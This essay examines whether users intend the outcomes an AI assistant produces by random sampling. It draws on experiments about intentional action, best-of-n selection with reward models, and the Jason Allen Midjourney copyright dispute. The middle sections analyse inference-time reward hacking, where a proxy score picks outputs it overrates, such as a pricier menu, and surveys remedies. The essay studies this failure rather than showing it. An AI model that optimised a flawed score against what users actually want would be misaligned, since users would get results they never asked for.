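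Quillien tested the idea by asking people whether an agent acted intentionally and, separately, whether the outcome happened because the agent wanted it, both on a scale from 1 to 7. In a version of the rifle story, 198 people each read about skilled and unskilled shooters aiming either at a bull's-eye or at a rich aunt. Averaged across both targets, agreement that the shooter acted intentionally was 6.65 for skilled shooters and 5.19 for unskilled ones, and agreement that the outcome happened because he wanted it was 6.56 and 5.35. Lack of skill lowered both ratings less when the shooter aimed at the aunt. Quillien attributes this to people seeing a wrongful desire as a stronger cause, but acknowledges that a person may also just look easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

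Quillien's most useful study for judging an AI assistant involves a gumball machine with two buttons. Button G normally draws from a container of mostly green gumballs, and button P from one of mostly purple. A girl wants green, presses G and gets green. Depending on the version, she either knows what the buttons do or presses one at random, and the machine either works properly or draws from the wrong container because of a mix-up. The 142 people whose answers he analysed gave higher ratings of intention when she knew the buttons (4.88 against 2.91) and when the machine worked (4.65 against 3.14).

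Whether the machine worked also affected the ratings more when the girl knew what each button did. Quillien had predicted this, because a reliable link between the button and the gumball connects her wish to the gumball only if the wish led her to press that button. The mix-up lowered the ratings substantially, even though it happened after she had pressed the button and changed nothing in her mind. This is hard to explain with accounts based on control, since she had no control over anything by then.

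Across the twelve conditions of Quillien's three studies, average ratings of intention and of causation were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98. This correlation doesn't show that one judgment produces the other, and in the two-button study Quillien estimated that causal judgments accounted for only about half of the effect of the mix-up. Some lucky successes are also hard to explain by causal judgments. In two stories by Thomas Nadelhoffer, a man correctly guesses a ten-digit code. If the code wins him a million dollars, people say he did not win intentionally, but if it stops a nuclear reactor from exploding, they say he prevented the explosion intentionally. Quillien finds it intuitive that the explosion was averted because the man wanted to prevent it, but concedes that current models of causal judgment don't readily explain this.

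### Knowing how to do it

On a rival account, lucky agents lack knowledge. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) argue in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* that doing something intentionally depends partly on knowing a way to do it. They borrow an example in which Susie smokes because she believes this annoys Joe. He is actually annoyed by her tapping on the cigarette packet, which she does whenever she smokes. She succeeds in annoying him, but not intentionally, because she doesn't know what annoys him.

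The first study involved 478 people and three stories. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He thinks that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact, Susan got it and the address is hers, so his two mistakes cancel out and his message reaches the right person. In the control version, he is right on both counts. Participants rated how much they agreed that he had intentionally emailed the person who got the promotion, from −50 (strong disagreement) to 50 (strong agreement). Across the three stories, the average was 43 when the agent's beliefs were sound and −10 when they were true only by luck.

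The luck in these stories came from beliefs, not a random draw, so they are more like the case in which the assistant confuses the team lunch with a client lunch and lands on the right day than like an ordinary 60 percent draw. In the next study, which did involve a draw, Alvin's employer makes every employee enter a lottery for a cruise by picking a number from one to a million. Alvin hates cruises, picks a number at random and, as he expects, loses. Participants gave "Alvin intentionally lost the lottery" an average rating of 2, close to neutral, although he had a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of losing. When he knew that the chief executive had fixed the winning number and deliberately picked a different one, the average was 44.

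Pavese and colleagues take this as support for their view, because only the second Alvin knows how to lose. Quillien's account could also explain it. The first Alvin would almost certainly have lost even if he had wanted a cruise, so his wish to lose made almost no difference. The second Alvin knew the winning number and could have picked it.

Another of their stories is harder for the knowledge account to explain. A spy must send a signal at exactly four o'clock. Her clock stopped at four the day before, but she happens to look at it at exactly four and sends the signal on time. Ratings of intention fell from 44 with a working clock to 14 with the stopped one, but people still agreed that she knew how to send the signal on time (44 against 40). Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking of what she could normally do, so they asked more specifically about that day and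 that device. This time, agreement that she knew how did fall, from 46 to 31.

Researchers also disagree about how much knowledge intentional action needs. Kirley accepts that it draws on know-how but denies that a person must know they have it. A dancer with stage fright may think she will get a difficult move wrong and still perform it intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that intentional action doesn't require knowledge at all, because the two differ in how much failure they allow in similar circumstances. This difference matters for an assistant that misses the user's wish in four runs out of ten. Quillien sees less conflict, since someone who knows how to do something will usually succeed under slightly different conditions, which makes their desire a robust cause.

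### Random means to a wanted end

Suppose Brown will win a game if he rolls a six. He rolls one and wins. Many people find it more natural to say that Brown won the game intentionally than that he rolled a six intentionally, though the two were equally likely and he wanted both. This is *Kraemer's puzzle*, after the philosopher Eric Kraemer, who discussed it in 1978. He thought Brown had more control over winning because he could have declined to play. E. J. Lowe objected in 1980 that Brown could equally have declined to roll the die.

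In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese and Henne answer that Brown knows he can win by rolling a six, but knows no reliable way to roll one. Quillien asks instead what would have happened if the wish had been different. In his example, Joan wants to kill Bill, so she pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random, because box eight contains poison. If she hadn't wanted Bill dead, she wouldn't have pulled the lever. If she had merely wanted box three to open, she would still have pulled the lever, and box eight might still have opened.

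The puzzle is much stronger for killings than for harmless games. When Quillien asked 673 people about similar cases, they rated killing Bill with a randomly aimed arrow 6.01 for intention on average, but sending the arrow down his path only 2.62. For a game-show contestant who needed a green ball to win a car, the averages were 2.70 for winning the car and 2.20 for getting the ball. Participants denied about equally that she won the car because she wanted to and that she got the ball because she wanted to, so Quillien's account does not explain the small difference between her two intention ratings. Both ratings were low, so the contestant's win doesn't become clearly intentional just because it was her ultimate goal.

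Setiya gives an opposing case in which someone with no idea how to defuse a bomb cuts a wire at random, and the timer stops. Setiya says this person defused the bomb intentionally without knowing how. Pavese and Henne reply that know-how comes in degrees, and that the person at least knew that cutting the right wire would defuse the bomb. This reply is so flexible that it is hard to say what would count against their view.

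### Would a deterministic model solve the problem?

Would a lucky match still be lucky, or would it count as intended, if the output were not drawn at random? Pavese and Henne tested a similar question. Jane, a game-show contestant, presses a button that opens one of ten doors, and she knows there is a car behind door three. In one version, the producers have fixed the button so that it always opens door three, but Jane doesn't know this. In another, she does. The table gives average agreement that she acted intentionally, on the scale from −50 to 50.

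| How the outcome comes about | The means (opening door three) | The end (winning the car) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, averaged over four similar stories | −28 | −11 |
| Secretly rigged button | −20 | −8 |
| Rigged button, and Jane knows | 44 | 43 |

Secretly making success certain therefore did little to make it seem intentional, but telling Jane made a great difference. In a further experiment, Pavese and Henne randomly assigned 598 people to the informed or uninformed version, and Jane's knowledge of the button again raised both ratings. It did not reliably shrink the gap between the door and the car, which weakens their solution to Kraemer's puzzle but not the finding that her knowledge matters.

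At temperature zero, the lunch assistant would be almost as predictable as Jane's button. A user who didn't know this would be like the uninformed Jane, while one who had seen the assistant choose Friday for twenty vague requests would be more like the informed Jane and might reasonably rely on it to do so again.

But the case of Earl the bowler shows that people don't always require the agent to know that success is likely. Quillien speculates that the difference is whether the reliable set-up is normal. Bowling pins are normally wooden, so people imagine Earl succeeding again. A rigged game show is abnormal, so they imagine the game as it should have been, with doors opening at random. If he is right, judgments about deterministic assistants could change as people come to expect such tools to be reliable.

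An assistant that read "next week" as next Friday for everyone, including people who mean Monday, would be right only by luck for a user who means Friday, even if it were right every time. Its reading would not depend on what that user meant.

### One draw in the lunch example

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying the accounts to the lunch is an extrapolation. On Quillien's account, whether the user intended the result depends on how it would have changed with the user's wish. The wish to move the lunch at all was necessary, because without it there would have been no message. Its effect was also robust, since every likely outcome puts the lunch in the following week. So on this account, the user acted intentionally under the description "moved the lunch to next week".

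"Moved it to next Friday" is different. Suppose that if the user had meant Monday, they would have typed the same words, and everything else the assistant could see would have been the same. The model would have received the same text, and outcome A would still have had a probability of 60 percent, so the user's preference for Friday could not have affected the draw.

Quillien and German describe causal judgment as depending roughly on how closely a cause and its effect go together across imagined alternatives, so we can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the user is equally likely to want Friday or Monday, and an assistant given a named day produces the right result 98 percent of the time and the other day 2 percent of the time. The last column is the correlation between wanting Friday and getting outcome A, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always go together.

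| What the user would type | Chance of A if they want Friday | Chance of A if they want Monday | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Next week", whichever day they want | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| "Next week" for Friday, but "next Monday" for Monday | 60% | 2% | 0.63 |
| The day they want, by name | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

The user in the top two rows may have typed the same message and received the same result. The rows differ in what the user would have typed if they had wanted something else. If team lunches are always on Fridays, a user may leave the day out because they want the usual one, and would have mentioned Monday if they had wanted that instead. The omission then depends on their wish, which partly explains why the output matches it. If they left the day out because they didn't think about how the request would read, the omission doesn't depend on their wish and the match can't be explained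 that way.

This also explains why a 60 percent success rate can mean different things. A basketball player who makes 60 percent of their free throws presumably scores intentionally when the ball goes in. If they had wanted to hit the rim, they would have aimed there and usually missed the basket. The user who writes "next week" whether or not they want Friday succeeds just as often, but has not aimed at Friday.

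People might imagine alternatives other than those in the table. If they compare the actual user with one who wanted the lunch left alone, the wish looks necessary and only its robustness is in doubt. The closest experimental parallel would then be the girl with one gumball machine and good odds, about whom participants were lukewarm.

On the knowledge account, the user knows a reliable way to get the lunch moved to next Friday, which is to type "next Friday". They probably don't know that typing "next week" will do it, because those words lead to Monday a quarter of the time. If they expected Friday and got it, they were right partly by luck, as the spy was with her stopped clock. Both accounts therefore support the conclusion that a user who would have typed "next week" for either day intentionally moved the lunch to next week but was lucky that it went to Friday.

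### How an assistant differs from a rifle

Unlike a marksman's bullet, an assistant interprets what its user wants, and it may know more about the user than the message contains. Quillien and German describe a king whose advisers put a sensor on his head that shows them what he wants. The advisers find that he would favour a bridge, so they build one without asking him. The king's wish caused the bridge, but he didn't build it intentionally, because the wish never led him to decide anything. An assistant that read the user's notes and moved the lunch without a request would be acting like these advisers.

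With an actual request, the user has decided something and left part of the work to the assistant. Suppose the assistant chooses Friday because it has looked at a year of team lunches. The result then depends on the user's habits, even though the message doesn't mention them. A manager who says "move it to next week" to a secretary of ten years, and gets the usual Friday, has probably moved the lunch to Friday intentionally, because the manager knows that the secretary knows the usual day. The secretary's skill makes the result reliable, and the manager only has to know when to rely on it. The two accounts could disagree about a new user whose assistant behaves the same way, because the user's habits steer the result but the user doesn't know that they will.

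Delegating a task doesn't always make the result intentional. Kirley points out that a strong applicant who gets into a prestigious medical school did not get in intentionally, because too much of the outcome is beyond their control, such as the other applicants. Unlike an admissions committee, an assistant has the job of giving the user what they want. If it is trying to do that and is good at it, the user's wish can affect the result in a way that an applicant's wish can't.

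The user can also intervene after sending the message, whereas the marksman can do nothing after firing. If the assistant shows a proposed date and the user would change it if it were Monday, the user is like the copier who checks his stack and redoes the copies that failed. The user could also compare several draws and pick one. But a user who sends the request and never checks the result has only one attempt. For them, whether the wish for Friday shaped the result depends on what they put in the message and what information the assistant already had.

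## Does generating many outputs and choosing one make the result more intended?

If the assistant drew up four proposals for moving the lunch and the user picked one, the user would have a say in the result after the draws as well as before them. This is best-of-n with a person as the chooser, although in practice a program usually does the picking. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's outputs without retraining the model. It has three steps:

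1. Draw n candidate outputs for the same request, each independently of the others.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Deliver the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

An assistant that takes actions also has to keep the candidates as drafts until one is chosen. If it sent four calendar invitations and then withdrew three, the eleven colleagues would still have received all four.

### Three kinds of chooser

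The user may choose the output, and they know what they want but won't read hundreds of drafts. A system may instead choose using a proxy score, an automatic rating that stands in for the user's judgment. This rating usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. The system may also use a checker, a program that passes or fails each candidate, such as a suite of tests for code.

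The table shows the chance of getting outcome A, in which the lunch is next Friday with the usual menu and no fee. It assumes the user picks A whenever it appears. The checker tests only whether the lunch is next Friday, so it passes A, C and D. If nothing passes, the assistant changes nothing. The proxy score ranks C, which has the more expensive menu, above A, and A above B and D.

| Candidates | User chooses | Date checker chooses | Proxy score chooses |
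|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 72% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 65% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 80% | 19% |

### When the user chooses

With four candidates, the user misses A only if none of the four draws is A, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. A user who typed the same words but meant Monday would find B among the four 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The result now depends on which day the user wanted. The correlation between wanting Friday and getting outcome A was 0 for a single draw. With four candidates, it rises to 0.69 if users who want Monday accept next Friday when none of the candidates is for Monday, and to 0.97 if they reject all four instead.

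The method helps one user more than the other. The user who wants Monday would need 13 candidates to do as well as the other user does with four, because the model produces Monday less often.

These figures also assume that the user reads each proposal to the end. Someone who looks only at the dates and takes the first proposal for next Friday will sometimes take C or D without noticing, and will get A no more often than the date checker does.

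### When a checker chooses

The date checker levels off at 80 percent because 75 percent of drafts are on next Friday and only 60 percent are A. Drawing more drafts raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing draft is right. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan showed in 2024 that computer code has the same problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recounts their findings that wrong programs that pass the tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

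A buggy checker can accept many wrong outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares buggy checkers with strict ones on automatically generated cases. The buggy code checker accepted about 56 percent of the wrong outputs, and the buggy checker for tool calls, the structured commands an assistant uses to operate other software, accepted 87 percent. The strict checkers accepted none. The buggy tool-call checker looked for the required fields but could accept wrong values in them, so a calendar command could pass with the wrong date.

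Checkers also reject good outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a common grader for school mathematics that searches for "The answer is" and a number, and so fails correct solutions that are worded differently. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of one set of software tests that found 28 defects, including 24 that rejected correct work and 2 that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. For selection, wrongly accepting an output is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the user receives the bad output, while a wrong rejection only requires another draw.

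### When a proxy score chooses

If the score ranks C first, the user gets A only when C never comes up and A comes up at least once. The chance of that is 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ, where 0.9ⁿ is the chance that no draw is C, and 0.3ⁿ is the chance that every draw is B or D.

Adding a second candidate helps more often than it hurts. After one draw, 30 percent of runs have only B or D, and a second draw adds an A to 60 percent of those, a gain of 18 percentage points. Another 60 percent of runs already have A, and in a tenth of them the second draw is C, which displaces it, a loss of 6 points. A third draw gains 5.4 points and loses 7.2, because few runs still have only B or D and many have an A that C can displace. With 16 candidates, C wins 81 percent of the time, although the model produces it in only 10 percent of draws. The average winning score never falls as the number of candidates grows, so a developer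 who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

Real reward models can behave this way. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, with 512 stored answers to each problem. As n increased, the average score of the winning answer kept rising, but the share of winning answers that were correct peaked and then fell.

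### How far selection can move the outputs

Selection changes the probabilities of what the user receives. Researchers often measure the change by its KL divergence,

KL = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where p(y) is the probability of output y in a single draw and q(y) its probability after selection. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for best-of-n it can never exceed log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this limit is 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.93 for 1,024, so each doubling of n adds less than 0.7. Earlier researchers had taken the formula for the exact divergence, as Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*.

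In the lunch example, selecting among four candidates by proxy score gives a divergence of 0.45. Letting the user choose gives 0.40, if the user picks at random when A is missing. The two methods change the probabilities by nearly the same amount, but the user gets A 65 percent of the time with the proxy score and 97 percent of the time when choosing directly. The bound limits how much selection can change the outputs, but a user also needs to know whether the change is an improvement.

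### Why more search can hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define the problem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Suppose that raising a setting, such as n, raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the original model. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the average true quality is lower than it was at the threshold. In the lunch example, where true quality is 1 for A and 0 for anything else, the threshold is n = 2.

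Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an object is worth, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated it and so pays too much. Likewise, the top-scoring candidate out of hundreds is likely to have scored higher than it deserves.

They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions that best-of-n meets, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since some proxy scores never cause hacking. A score that ranked A first would keep helping this user as n grew. One that ranked Monday first and next Friday second would do harm at every n above 1, with the chance of A dropping from 60 to 54 percent at n = 2.

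What matters is how good the very highest-scoring outputs are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, line up a model's possible outputs from the lowest score to the highest. If Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at position u in that line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then the expected quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight near u = 1. With 64 candidates, nearly half the winners come from the top 1 percent of outputs. In the lunch example, B and D fill the bottom 30 percent of the line, A the next 60 percent and C the top 10 percent. Q is therefore 1 for u between 0.3 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere, and the integral is again 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

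Gui and colleagues also show how the kind of error in a score affects the result. Suppose a score is the true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on the quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality, and the chosen output keeps improving as candidates are added. If huge errors are more common, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, and with enough candidates, choosing by score does no better than choosing at random. For errors between these cases, the benefit levels off. If the errors are largest for bad outputs, even bell-curve errors can make choosing by score worse than choosing at random.

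On real data, however, they found that failures were rare. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures were in code generation. This is reassuring for modest values of n, but a test with 32 responses cannot rule out a decline at 500.

### Choosing more cautiously

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal method. Once n is large enough, the shortfall in true quality is at most a constant times

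R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

where R is the highest possible quality, ε is the typical error of the score on the model's ordinary outputs, and C measures how rarely the model produces the ideal outputs. The part that shrinks with n reflects the chance that no good candidate has turned up, and the part that grows reflects the danger of picking one that the score badly overrates. This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss really does grow like √n on some tasks, but on others the score's errors may do no harm.

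Their remedy, the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm, accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so one unusually high score cannot dominate the selection. They prove that its guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. The table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K with four reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates.

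| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The margins of error are about one point, so the cautious method clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also slightly favours that method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at its best setting. Using a better reward model made far more difference than using a bad one more cautiously.

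Another remedy is to choose less strictly. In soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced, a candidate with score r is chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature for the choice. Suppose the scores for C, A, B and D are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and λ is 0.2. With a very large number of candidates, the user would get A about 77 percent of the time, whereas always taking the top score would make C almost certain. A and C have nearly equal scores, so it still matters that the model produces A six times as often. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that softening helps most when the proxy score is poor.

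Khalaf and colleagues tested softening on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score agree with true quality except among the top-scoring 5 percent of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned softening gave an average quality 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random, and HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the setting at which further selection stops improving true quality.

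The right degree of caution in choosing a candidate may vary between requests. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue for caution when many candidates score close to the maximum and for boldness when high scores are rare. Their method estimates which case applies and adjusts the choice accordingly. In tests with up to 1,024 candidates, best-of-n often lost accuracy as n grew, and InferenceTimePessimism often stopped improving early. The adaptive method avoided both problems in many of the combinations tested. However, its estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and an assistant would normally draw far fewer than that to reschedule a lunch.

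Researchers don't all measure success the same way. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win-rate, or how often an output wins a head-to-head comparison. They prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal by that measure and propose a variant of best-of-n that eliminates reward hacking. In the lunch example, the user either gets what they wanted or doesn't, so average quality is the chance of a match and is easier to interpret than win-rate.

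Several of these remedies need true ratings. HedgeTune needs them for a sample of outputs, while the method of Schweisthal and colleagues needs only one per prompt. One of their rules for choosing n goes back to a single draw unless the data show an improvement with high confidence. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, pool several models and use a small sample of true ratings to set each one's weight. They also show that adding models eventually stops helping if the models share the same errors, so three reward models that all overrate expensive menus would be little better than one. A program can often supply the true ratings in mathematics, but for lunches someone would have to ask the users.

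### Does choosing supply the control that a single draw lacks?

The case that choosing makes the result more intended is strongest when the user makes the choice. Many people hesitate to say that Brown, who needed a six to win his game, rolled it intentionally. But if the rules let him keep rolling until he gets a six, he can intentionally end up with one, even though he didn't intentionally make any particular roll a six. Similarly, a user who rejects three proposals for the lunch and accepts the fourth didn't control any of the draws, but the lunch is next Friday because they wanted it then. They also know they can get that result by looking until it appears.

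But whoever chooses can pick only from the outputs the model generated. A user who wants Wednesday could read a thousand proposals from this assistant without finding one for that day. Huang and colleagues quantify this limit with a coverage measure, C. If only one outcome is acceptable, C is 1 divided by the probability of that outcome, so it is 1.7 for next Friday, 4 for Monday and infinite for Wednesday. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies on an imperfect score can overcome poor coverage (a high C), however many candidates it draws.

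This objection is correct about what selection can't do, but it doesn't show that the user chose next Friday unintentionally. A diner who orders soup from a menu the chef wrote still orders it intentionally, but doesn't make the soup. Likewise, the user who picks A moves the lunch to next Friday intentionally, provided the move takes effect only when they choose it, but they didn't devise the plan for moving it.

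The objection is stronger for details that the user didn't compare. If all four drafts invited the whole department instead of the team, and the user picked one for its date, that choice would not make the long guest list intentional. Nor would it make a more expensive menu intentional if the user didn't notice that the chosen draft included one. Selection gives the user control only over features that differ between drafts and that the user considers. To control the rest, the user has to change the request, which changes what the model is likely to produce.

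Even a good proxy score does not give the user this control. Suppose it ranked outcome A, next Friday, first, so that choosing from four candidates gave that date 97 percent of the time. If the score depended only on the words of the request and the draft, a user who typed the same words but meant Monday would also get next Friday 97 percent of the time. The correlation between wanting Friday and getting outcome A would still be 0. Selection would make a match much more likely for the user who meant Friday and much less likely for the user who meant Monday, but neither result would depend on what the user wanted. A score that also used the user's calendar would be different, because the user's habits would then affect the choice.

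A score can even fail to reflect the request. Gui and colleagues had a reward model rate answers to competition mathematics problems without showing it the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When the model was shown the questions, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and did not clearly decline after that. But accuracy also showed no clear decline when they masked the questions and kept the usual format, so the unusual format may have caused more of the decline than the missing information did.

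### When the user doesn't know about the selection

Suppose a service draws four candidates, uses the proxy score from the table to choose one, and shows the user only that one, with no sign of the other three. The user is in the same position as someone who gets a single draw from a different model that produces A 65 percent of the time, C 34 percent and B about 1 percent.

Hidden selection therefore changes the user's odds without giving them a choice. The user is like the uninformed Jane on the game show. Secretly rigging her button did little to persuade people that she had won intentionally. If hidden selection makes an assistant more reliable, the user may get what they want more often and still have no more control than before.

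Users can rely on a pattern they have learned from experience without knowing the mechanism behind it, as they can with a deterministic model. The pattern may come from the model or from a score that ranks its drafts.

Users' ignorance matters more when the score has a bias they could have corrected. A user who knew the score favoured expensive menus could have added "same menu" to the request. If the developers had designed the score to favour such menus, outcome C would depend on what the developers wanted. On Quillien's account, the developers would then have a better claim than the user to have brought C about intentionally, at least under the description "got customers to spend more".

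Selection can also happen during training, before the user types anything. Aminian and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2, a model from 2023, used outputs chosen by best-of-n selection as examples for further training. Other researchers train models to reproduce the results of selection directly, so that a single draw has roughly the same odds of producing a given output as picking the best of several. Suppose one user gets a single draw from such a model, and another unknowingly gets the best of four from the original. They may have typed the same words and faced the same odds. It would be strange to call the second user's output more intended just because a program discarded three others.

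## Does approving an output afterwards make it what the user intended?

Suppose the assistant shows no draft. At eleven o'clock it moves the lunch to next Friday and switches to the more expensive menu (outcome C). At noon the user reads its report and replies "Perfect, thanks." This reply does not make outcome C what the user intended. An intention guides an action before and during it, and a reply sent at noon cannot have caused a booking the assistant made at eleven.

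The reply could still do up to three things. It could reveal an intention the user already had, for instance if they had been meaning to order something better than sandwiches. It could express a new intention to keep the booking as it now stands. The user could also use it to accept responsibility, so that they pay the bill whatever they wanted at eleven. A user can accept responsibility without ever having wanted the food, for example if they think the menu is a waste of money but can't face an argument with the caterer.

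A user who approves a draft before anything is booked is still approving details that someone or something else chose. Lawyers have argued this point at length in a dispute over a picture.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with the image generator Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in September 2024 he sued.

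The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) sets out the government's side. By Allen's account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time, and he could pick one and ask for four variations on it. He then accepted an image, enlarged it and retouched it in Photoshop. His attorney explained that "accepted" meant Allen found the image attractive, wanted to develop it, and thought it similar to what he had intended. The word "similar" implies that Allen approved some things he had not had in mind.

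The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, so the dispute is mainly about the image as it came out of Midjourney.

Allen argues that copyright law requires very little of an author. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) says he relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a photograph, even though he used a camera to make it. Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?* includes a passage in which Allen says that a camera captures the photograph "in a literal sense", yet nobody disputes who its author is. He adds that artists have always kept results they did not plan, and that photographers can own lucky shots.

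Allen's best authority on approval is *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 appeal about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver's bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, might accidentally produce a new variation on the original, and that the engraver "may adopt it as his and copyright it". Allen reasons that he can likewise adopt what Midjourney produced by chance.

### The government's reply

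The government mainly argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, which doesn't make the collector the painter. In an earlier case, a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he was not their author. But another court held that a man who had a printer assemble his maps could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer only had to carry it out.

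The government argues that Midjourney did more than carry out instructions, citing how much the results of a single prompt can vary. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four quite different bunnies, several with their ears up and at least one looking unhappy. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different green jugs. According to Midjourney's guide, asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and the system would randomise whatever a user left out. The government says this variation shows how much of each picture came from the software, but it doesn't say that randomness rules out copyright.

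The government replies that the remark in *Alfred Bell* was not part of what the court had to decide, and that it concerned an engraver's own work. Thunder may have jolted the engraver's hand, but the engraver still made the mark. Nobody can adopt another person's work merely by approving it. Allen concedes in his own motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

This reply is strong on authorship, but it understates the effect of Allen's earlier choices. The government says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole image. Yet it also describes the variations feature, which produced new images resembling the one he had picked. Where he used it, his earlier choices did shape the later images, though only in style and composition. The government also limits its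 argument to the technology Allen used, and excludes newer models that let people edit an image in plain English.

### Authorship and intention are different tests

Allen sees his 624 attempts as persistence in pursuit of a vision. The government sees them as a sign that he couldn't control the result and had to keep trying until the system happened to produce something he liked. Both can be right about intention. The attempts produced about 2,500 images, and if Allen rejected the others because they lacked the mood he wanted, the mood of the final picture depended on his wish, though the folds of a particular dress probably did not, unless he was comparing dresses.

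Authorship and intention are different tests, and a person can meet one without meeting the other. The startled engraver would be the author of a line they never meant to draw. The home builder may have got exactly the floor plan he wanted, but the court held that he was not its author. The government says in its reply that whether originality requires intention is "not at issue" in Allen's case. It cites a 1945 decision in which the court left the point open and doubted whether anyone could separate the intended from the inadvertent "in the work of genius". A ruling either way on Allen's authorship would therefore not establish whether he intended the picture or every figure in it.

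There appears to be no ruling yet. The law firm McBrayer expected one in the second or third quarter of 2026, but Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) treated the case as undecided on 7 July, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December. It seems settled that an AI cannot itself be the author, because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a man who had named one as author (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office have drawn a bright line for how much a human must add. A dispute over a cartoon character that took seven prompts may test how little human input is enough (Brumfiel, *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, 2026).

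The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be an author. But a person can own a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material. The Office applied this distinction to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kristina Kashtanova illustrated with Midjourney. It registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

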